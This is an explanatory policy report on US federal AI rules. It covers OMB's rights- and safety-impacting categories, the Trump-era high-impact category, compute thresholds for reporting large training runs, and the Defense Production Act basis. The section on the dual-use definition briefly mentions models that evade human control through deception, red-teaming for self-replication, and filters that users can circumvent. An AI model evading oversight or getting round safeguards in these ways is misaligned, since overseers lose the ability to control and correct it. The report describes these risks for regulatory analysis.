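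Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. The draft deadline had been 1 August, but OMB extended it after many commenters said it was too soon. An agency could ask for one extension of up to a year for a particular use if it explained how it would limit the risks in the meantime.

A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground gave officials considerable discretion, which worried commenters, and some wanted OMB to abolish waivers. OMB kept them but required agencies to review each one every year and publish a summary with reasons.

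The practices did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI used as part of a national security system. Agencies did not have to follow them when evaluating a product they might buy or testing a system under controlled conditions, and the memorandum did not cover basic research. States that run programmes with federal money did not have to follow the practices either. This left a large gap in the coverage of benefits, since states administer food stamps and Medicaid. For those programmes, Biden had asked only for the plan and guidance in the table.

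OMB also refused to ban any use outright. Commenters had proposed banning uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, but OMB answered that agencies already had to stop using AI when they could not manage its risks. It declined to commit to cutting the budgets of agencies that broke the rules.

### Software that flags benefit fraud

Suppose a federal agency pays benefits to one million people, 10,000 of whom are cheating, and buys software that looks for fraud. The software flags 8,000 of the cheaters and 2% of the 990,000 honest recipients, or 19,800 people. About 71% of the people it flags are therefore innocent, even though it catches most of the cheaters and rarely flags an honest person.

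OMB lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among the uses of AI that agencies must presume are rights-impacting. An agency using software for this purpose would discover false flags when it tested the software on real cases, and would have to consider how these errors harm honest recipients. If staff stopped payments as soon as the software flagged a case, its use would be hard to justify. The agency could instead have trained investigators check each flagged case while payments continued.

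The agency would also compare error rates across demographic groups. If the software flagged 2% of honest recipients overall but 5% of those from one ethnic group, the agency would need to find out why. The cause might be a proxy for ethnicity, such as frequent changes of address. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the software for decisions.

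Other protections are weaker in fraud cases. The agency does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely against fraud, since people committing fraud could opt out to avoid detection. It also does not have to consult the people it is investigating, though OMB told agencies to consider asking outside groups and experts about the technology. A recipient whose payments stop because of the software should receive notice, a way to contact the agency, and information about any right to appeal. The agency may delay that notice during an active investigation.

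Because investigators check every flag, the Chief AI Officer could argue that their findings, not the software's score, are the principal basis for stopping payments. The software would then fall outside both definitions even though it is on the list. But the score would still determine who is investigated, including 19,800 honest people.

### A suicide-risk model on both lists

Some uses fall into both categories. OMB put the same entry on medical AI in each list, covering diagnosis, treatment and "risk assessments for suicide". If a government hospital uses a model to score suicide risk from patients' records, and staff telephone the patients with the highest scores, all 15 practices apply.

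The opt-out is the hardest requirement to reconcile with safety. Some patients will reasonably object to a computer searching their records for signs of suicide risk, but those who opt out may include people whom a call would have saved. The Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out on the grounds that it would increase risks to safety overall. A waiver seems defensible if a high score leads only to a phone call, but much less so if it could lead to involuntary treatment.

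Notice also works badly, because the patient in most danger may be one the model misses, and the hospital cannot notify someone it does not know it has failed. Only better testing can really protect that patient. Even accurate predictions could raise a question of fairness. If men in this hospital die by suicide more often than women, a model that uses sex as a factor might find more of the patients at risk but miss more of the women. OMB required the hospital to check for this difference and to reduce it if it amounted to harmful bias, but did not say how many more missed patients of one sex would be acceptable in order to find more of the other.

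### Whether the rules slowed useful AI

The agencies' yearly AI inventories first identified rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in 2024. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* lists the 2024 edition as current as of 16 December. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reported that that edition contained roughly 2,133 uses. Agencies placed 351 of them, or 16.5%, in one or both categories, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

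Critics thought the rules would hold back useful software. Some commenters told OMB that its definitions would cover harmless uses, and that agencies could not fully document the training data of very large models. Trump's officials later made a similar complaint about bureaucracy. In an April 2025 fact sheet quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, the White House said it wanted Chief AI Officers to be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The complaint is plausible, since an agency might have to complete all 15 practices for one small but sensitive system.

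Defenders can reply that the practices did not apply to five-sixths of reported uses. Biden had also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. The number of reported uses roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, though clearer reporting instructions explain part of the increase. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies and found other obstacles, including a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, difficulties with procurement and funding, and low public trust.

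The evidence is inconclusive because the minimum practices were mandatory for only four months before Trump's OMB replaced them, and inventories omit projects that agencies never started. But the practices are hard to blame for most of the delay, since agencies had the same problems with ordinary software.

### What Trump's OMB kept and dropped

On 3 April 2025 Vought replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, which merged the two categories into one, called high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to important services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets.

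Many of the safeguards remain. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, have an independent reviewer check the assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should still have access to human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Agencies must also let the public submit feedback where appropriate, which is less demanding than consulting affected communities.

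Vought dropped the duty to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, and the general right to opt out. He also removed the separate requirement to test for differences between demographic groups. Agencies must still describe how they will deal with unlawful discrimination, but they could miss disparities they don't measure. The safeguards he removed were the ones most closely tied to the Blueprint, and those that remain are closer to ordinary risk management.

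Pilot programmes became exempt if they were small, temporary and approved by the Chief AI Officer. People in a pilot should be able to opt out when possible, so they may have a choice that they lose once the agency adopts the system permanently.

Vought's M-25-21 also changed the presumption. It has a similar list of sensitive uses, including fraud detection, but a listed use counts only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quoted two critics of this wording. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's policies, said it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Their criticism is sound, but it applies partly to Biden's OMB too, since both of its definitions also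 used "principal basis". However, the 2024 lists included systems that only influenced a decision, at least until a Chief AI Officer ruled otherwise.

### Compliance by 2026

Vought gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance, so those behind on the December 2024 deadline gained another 16 months. The 2025 inventories, which agencies began publishing in January 2026 after a government shutdown, listed more than 3,600 AI uses, 69% more than a year earlier. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA, for instance, went from 18 uses to 425, and told FedScoop that this was mainly because it had started to include research projects.

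Agencies labelled 445 of these uses high-impact, or 12.3% of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, including a tool for summarising clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres, as GovExec (2026) reported. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for systems they had presumed were high-impact but decided were not.

To see whether agencies were relabelling their systems, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. It could not match every use because some agencies did not give their systems permanent identification numbers. Of the matched uses that had been rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (85%) became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

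The record on safeguards was much worse, with more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacking some of the required information about how agencies were managing their risks. Missing information does not prove that an agency skipped a test, and agencies compiled the inventories before the April 2026 deadline. Several agencies revised their inventories around that date, and FedScoop found that some added details while others removed the high-impact label. Both changes make an agency look more compliant, but only the added details give the public more information about its safeguards.

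Later reports suggest that the deadline did not solve these problems. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Hiring and pre-employment screening are both on Vought's list, so this advice relies heavily on the idea that the software only assists a human. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September an inspector general found that the Small Business Administration still needed an AI governance board, which both OMB memoranda had required, and better classification of high-impact uses.

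Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal disclosure standards. Staffing may be an even harder problem, because human oversight and appeals both require staff. In October, an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

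## Reporting duties for large training runs

OMB's rules affected private developers mainly as sellers to the government. In section 4.2 of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act to place duties directly on some developers. Companies that trained very large models had to report them to the Commerce Department, and anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report that too. They did not need permission, and section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop a training run or block a release, even if a company reported alarming test results.

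### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as some chemicals and machine tools. In section 3(k) of the order, which the Federal Register published on 1 November 2023, Biden applied the word to AI. A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that:

- learned from "broad data"
- "generally uses self-supervision", which means learning by predicting parts of the training data
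- has "at least tens of billions of parameters" (another word for weights)
- is applicable in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

The requirements of broad data and wide use exclude specialised systems such as chess engines. The word "generally" makes self-supervision a typical feature rather than a requirement, so a developer could not escape the definition just by relying heavily on other training methods. The size requirement is stricter and excludes a model with 7 billion parameters whatever it can do, but Biden did not say whether "tens of billions" starts at 10 billion or 20 billion.

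Only the last requirement concerns danger, and it is the hardest to apply. Biden specified no test for "high levels of performance", and a developer cannot run one before the model exists. The words "easily modified" extend the definition to abilities that a model does not yet have. A model that answers virology questions poorly would qualify if a week of further training on laboratory protocols would bring it to expert level, even if nobody had done that training. This matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then modify the model.

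Biden gave three examples of serious risks:

1. The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets.
3. It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons example depends on how much the model adds to what a novice could do without it. The cyberattack example covers many good security tools, because defenders also need to find weaknesses to fix them. The example about human control is the most unusual. It could refer either to a model that deceives its developers or to a person who uses a model to hide something from inspectors. On the first interpretation, Biden made loss of control over AI a reason for a legal duty.

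The words "such as" show that the list is incomplete, so a model that could help someone crash a stock exchange might also qualify as a risk to economic security. But a model would not qualify because it gave women worse career advice than men, so the definition almost entirely serves the catastrophic-risk agenda.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. A model that could help someone make a pathogen still meets it, even if the chatbot built on that model refuses to discuss pathogens. Otherwise a company could have avoided reporting by adding a filter, which a user might get around and a thief with the weights could remove. The rule treats careful and careless developers alike, which seems fair when the only consequence is a report, but would be harder to defend if the definition were used to decide which models a company could sell.

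### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Biden gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring information from companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to develop them. The word "potential" partly solves the problem that nobody knows a model's abilities in advance. Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- **Training:** current and planned work on such models, including how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
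- **Weights:** who owned and possessed them, and how the company secured them.
- **Red-teaming:** how the model performed in tests based on NIST guidance, and what the company had done to make it safer.

NIST had 270 days to write its guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report any red-team tests they had conducted on four subjects: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Bias was not on the list, although the order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs.

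Section 4.2 did not require companies to test whether their models could help someone develop bioweapons. A company that had never run such a test would have had no results to report, but officials would still have learned that it had not tested.

The reports on how companies protected their model weights could have filled a gap left by the voluntary commitments, since most signatories had published no evidence of such protection. Companies that withheld this information for fear of helping attackers could give it to the Commerce Department in confidence.

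The duty to report computing clusters was wider, applying to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company would have to report even if it had no models of its own. Officials could also learn from these reports where someone might train a very large model before anyone had announced one.

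### The thresholds and what they mean in practice

Biden told Commerce to define technical conditions for models and clusters, and to update them regularly. Until it did so, three thresholds applied:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data were primarily biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with machines in a single data centre and links faster than 100 gigabits per second

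The link speed helps distinguish a training cluster from a building full of ordinary servers. Chips training a model together have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections would leave them idle.

By the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the general threshold at

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion tokens. For comparison, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

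A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations per second has a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of the maximum, the same run takes about 29 days. Nvidia's A100, an older chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a single A100 would take about 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

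The smallest reportable cluster could train the smallest reportable model in about a month. A cluster half that size would take two months. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would still have to report the model.

### Hard cases

Suppose a laboratory trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of DNA and protein sequences. This takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^23 operations, more than four times the biology threshold. But the model does not have tens of billions of parameters, and sequences alone are hardly broad data.

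Section 4.2(a) refers to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, which suggests that the laboratory need not report. But Section 4.2(b) directs Commerce to require reports in the interim for "any model" above a threshold, which suggests that it must. The second reading makes more sense, because few specialised biology models would ever meet the full definition and the lower threshold would otherwise be almost useless. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which exceeded the lower threshold at a time when no publicly known model had passed the general one.

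The word "primarily" creates a different gap. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a general model on data that is 5% biological sequences. About 2.5 × 10^24 of those operations would go to biology, which is 25 times the biology threshold, but the developer would not have to report under either threshold.

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, contains 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The model easily meets the size requirement in section 3(k), which is based on how many parameters a model contains, but its training used only a thirtieth of the threshold compute.

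Numerical precision matters more for reporting clusters than for reporting models. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Executive Order 14110 defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one, though Commerce's export controls on chips do take the number of bits into account. Switching from 16 bits to 8 does not change the number of operations needed for a given model and dataset, but it lets a developer perform them in about half the time.

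Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is therefore just under the order's threshold at 16 bits and nearly double it at 8 bits. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the 8-bit figure if developers can train at 8 bits, in which case about 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate that 8-bit training is now probably the norm for the largest models.

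Post-training is the work developers do on a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning on specialised data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Biden did not say whether to count the compute used for this work toward the total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave it out. They argued that research linking compute to performance was about the main run, and that outside developers may fine-tune the same model many times. They also estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the main run's compute, and at most about 14% in nearly every case they knew of.

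But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, even though its training compute would still be far below the threshold. Their argument that post-training uses little compute has also become weaker. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main training run.

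The count excludes inference, the computation a model performs while answering questions. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering and often do better when they spend longer on it. A company can therefore make the same model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, without adding to its training total.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

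A foreign group can train a large model on chips rented from an American cloud company. In section 4.2(c) Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report such customers. A report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

The cloud duty had a different legal basis. In a letter in the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023), Biden told Congress that he was acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in response to the national emergency that Barack Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015. The duty therefore concerned models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity" rather than weapons in general, and it had no lower threshold for biology.

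The reporting rule for cloud companies also had a gap. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the rule covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could stay below the second threshold by renting half as many chips for two months instead of one, and the cloud company would have nothing to report.

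Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, published the proposal on 29 January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined the training reports with a broader plan to make cloud companies check who their foreign customers were. The companies would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer. Resellers abroad would have to run similar checks and report training runs to the American cloud company, which would pass the reports to Commerce.

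A company would have to report when it had "knowledge" that a transaction could let a foreign customer train such a model. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and said it could infer that awareness from "willful avoidance of facts". A company that rented 100,000 chips to one customer for a month could not avoid reporting by not asking what the chips were for. Smaller rentals are harder to judge because the customer might be running a finished model rather than training one. If the customer split a training run between two cloud companies, each company would see only its own part of the run.

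When Commerce asked about identity checks in 2021, some commenters replied that experienced attackers would evade them. Others expected restrictions on foreign customers to drive business to foreign providers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but argued that its methods would be ineffective. That criticism is more persuasive for small cyberattacks than for large training runs, because an attacker can rent a few servers under a false name, but it is much harder to hide who is paying for 100,000 chips.

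Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, so the cloud duty never took effect.

### From the first reports to a proposed rule

The duties on American developers did take effect. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) said that Commerce had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results.

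The public learned almost nothing about what companies reported. The DPA treats such information as confidential business data, and officials can disclose it only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This protected security details and dangerous test results, but it also kept outsiders from judging whether companies had answered fully or whether the government had used their answers.

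Biden had ordered ongoing reports, which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system that changed several of the conditions (Federal Register, 2024).

| | Interim conditions in the order | BIS proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Any training run above 10^26 operations |
| Biology models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
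| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Above 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster links | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |

Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero, which lets manufacturers advertise twice the normal speed. Excluding it meant that a cluster could not cross the threshold based on a speed developers rarely achieve. Raising the required link speed removed some clusters with slower links. Dropping the single-site condition brought in clusters spread across several buildings, which was sensible because companies were already connecting data centres to train larger models.

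BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one could halve its total. A training run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations would then count as 9 × 10^25 and fall below the reporting threshold.

The proposal defined training to include fine-tuning but did not settle how to count it. The reporting duty applied to any training "run" above 10^26 operations, and BIS did not say whether the main run and later reinforcement learning were one run or two. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have to report if these counted as one run, but not if they counted as two. A small company that lightly fine-tuned another company's very large model would probably not have to report under the proposal, but arguably would under the interim wording in Biden's order, which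 covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

Companies would notify BIS by email each quarter and then have 30 days to answer its questions. The questions had to cover training, weights and red-teaming, but BIS could add other subjects related to safety, reliability or national security. A company that no longer met the conditions for reporting would still have to confirm this for seven quarters. The rules would cover anyone in the United States and any organisation formed under American law, including universities, but not a Chinese company training a model in China.

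BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is oddly wide, since BIS had already surveyed the industry, though it may have wanted to keep the survey's results confidential. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, argued that the proposed rule was important despite its modest demands. Voluntary commitments let companies choose what to share and when. The rule would give that choice to BIS, and companies that refused to comply could face civil and criminal penalties. Officials would also gain experience interpreting companies' answers, which they would need for any stricter regulation later.

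The leading companies did not oppose the basic idea. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly instead of quarterly reporting, more time to answer questions, and careful handling of sensitive information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and wanted limits on how BIS could use it. Others objected on principle, including some who doubted that the DPA allowed such a rule. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the reliance on computing thresholds.

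Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. In November 2024, the AGORA legislation database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order two months later, so the January 2024 survey remained the only known collection of reports under section 4.2.

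### Which models have passed 10^26

In its September 2024 notice, BIS said the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Early the next year, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had crossed it.

The first general model to pass the threshold was probably xAI's Grok-3. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, dates it to February 2025, less than a month after Trump revoked the order. So no publicly known general model passed the threshold while the order was in force. The duties could still have applied to xAI before the revocation, because they covered planned training and large computing clusters as well as finished models.

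Epoch AI's estimates show how far the threshold was from the models people were using:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150% |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

The estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. Epoch AI puts the probable range at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates compute from a model's test scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is accurate enough for tracking the industry but much too imprecise for determining who has a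 legal duty to report.

By 2026, the largest models were probably far above the threshold. An estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 operations. It assumes 200,000 H100s, or a similar amount of other hardware, running at 8 bits and 40% of their maximum speed for three months:

(4 × 10^20) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27.

This is informed guesswork based on the power and chips that companies had available, not a disclosure by Anthropic.

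In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 models to 80. These figures do not count post-trained versions of the same model separately, so a regulator that counted each version would have many more to track.

### Whether compute is a good trigger

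Heim and Koessler made the most thorough case for compute thresholds. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage if they fail or someone misuses them. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Evading a threshold is difficult because a developer who uses less compute will usually get a weaker model.

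Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 29 days on 100,000 chips would cost about $140 million. A company with that much to spend can handle 333 hours of paperwork. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar argument, noting that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

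Critics reply that compute is a poor measure of danger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 threshold "arbitrary" and argues that researchers have strong incentives to get better results from less computation. The critics gained a good example on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Even with a generous allowance for R1's extra training, its total compute would be far below 10^26 operations.

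The critics are right that the threshold has no scientific basis. It is a round number, about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, and no model on the market in October 2023 reached it. But any other number would also have been somewhat arbitrary, and Biden told Commerce to revise it. A more serious problem, which R1 illustrates, is that a regulator who looks only at compute will miss some capable models. Raising or lowering the threshold would not completely solve this.

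How much this matters depends on what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it only as an "initial filter" for deciding which models to examine, and to choose safety measures after testing what the models could do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats compute as most useful at this early stage, and lists better data, optimisation and new designs as other ways to increase capability. Biden used the threshold in roughly this way. Reporting a harmless model took some of the developer's staff time. Officials might not hear about a dangerous model that the threshold missed, but they would have known no more about it without the rule.

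That defence justifies using training compute to decide which models must be reported, but not to judge which models are safe. A government that received reports only on the largest models might wrongly conclude that smaller ones were safe, when a specialised biology model could be far more useful to a poisoner than a much larger chatbot. The lower threshold for biology models was a reasonable attempt to address this problem, though it still relied on compute, an imperfect measure.

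*Data-Centric AI Governance* also points out that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their training compute. This hinders researchers, but it supports the case for mandatory reports. Commerce could have asked Anthropic directly whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The threshold is hard to keep up to date because there are good reasons both to lower it and to raise it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A fixed threshold would miss that model, so the threshold would have to fall to keep track of a particular danger. But chips also become cheaper and companies spend more, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that experience may have shown to be harmless. Raising it would keep the number of reports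 manageable.

Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would avoid much of this problem, but a regulator who wants to know about a training run before it begins has no model to test and still needs something to measure. Heim and Koessler therefore suggested combining compute with capability tests, and perhaps with the number of users once a model is on the market. A combined rule could cover a model like R1, but only after training.

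The European Union set a lower threshold than the order's 10^26 operations. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a total that, under the Act's recitals, includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level, but only two of its estimates exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The lower threshold gives the EU earlier warning but many more models to supervise.

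In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department also used 10^26 in a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced models. Trump's officials announced on 13 May that they were rescinding the rule, two days before some of its main requirements were due to take effect, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). California later used the same number in its law on frontier models, which requires developers to include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

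## The Defense Production Act as legal basis, and the order's revocation

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, to make AI developers report to the government. A week after he signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described it as applying "a 73-year-old national security law" to the AI industry. Critics thought he had stretched the law beyond its purpose. Trump revoked the order before any court had considered whether he had.

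### What the Defense Production Act allows

The original act had seven titles. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Three remain:

- **Title I** lets the president put the government's orders first. A company must accept such an order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Trump used this power in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed ingredients to makers of baby formula.
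- **Title III** lets the president pay for more supply through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Trump invoked it in March 2025 to increase mineral production, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) recounts.
- **Title VII** is a mixture of other powers. GAO, Congress's audit office, includes among them the power to "survey the industrial base for vulnerabilities".

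Section 4.2 of the order needed only the last of these powers, in section 705 of the act, because Biden was not buying a model or paying anyone to build one. Section 705 lets the president require reports and records from "any person", and inspect premises, as he thinks "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. He can also collect information for studies of how well American industry could "support the national defense". Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

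The Commerce Department had used section 705 for decades to study industries that supply the armed forces. In 2011 it made telecommunications companies disclose the foreign-made equipment in their networks and report security incidents. Its survey of AI developers in January 2024 used the same power, and its proposal that September would have added a quarterly reporting requirement to its existing regulations on industrial surveys. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI models. It said the government therefore needed to know whether American companies could supply enough of these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure.

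### The legal argument and the objections

The case for section 4.2 has three premises:

1. The DPA lets the president survey industry.
2. Advanced AI matters to national defence.
3. Continuing reports on training, security and test results are a survey of that kind.

Critics dispute the purposes for which the president may survey industry, though nobody seriously disputes the power itself. The most detailed critique is Mehra's (2025) *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra points out that section 705 ties the power to "the enforcement or administration" of the act, whose purpose is to ensure the country has the goods and services it needs for defence. On this view, officials may ask a shipyard how many hulls it could build in a war, but should not use the act to investigate an industry whose products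 are in no danger of running short. Mehra argues that AI was "not in short supply" and had brought in more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order.

In the Defense Production Act, Congress allowed studies of what industry could do for national defence without requiring a shortage first. Such a requirement would be odd, since planners need the information before supplies run out. The 2011 telecommunications survey, for example, was about spying.

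Whether advanced AI matters to national defence depends partly on a statutory definition that Congress has repeatedly widened. In 1950 the definition covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The definition now also includes homeland security, and critical infrastructure can be "physical or cyber-based". In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. That is a reasonable criticism of the law, but a weak argument that Biden broke it, because Congress wrote the definition.

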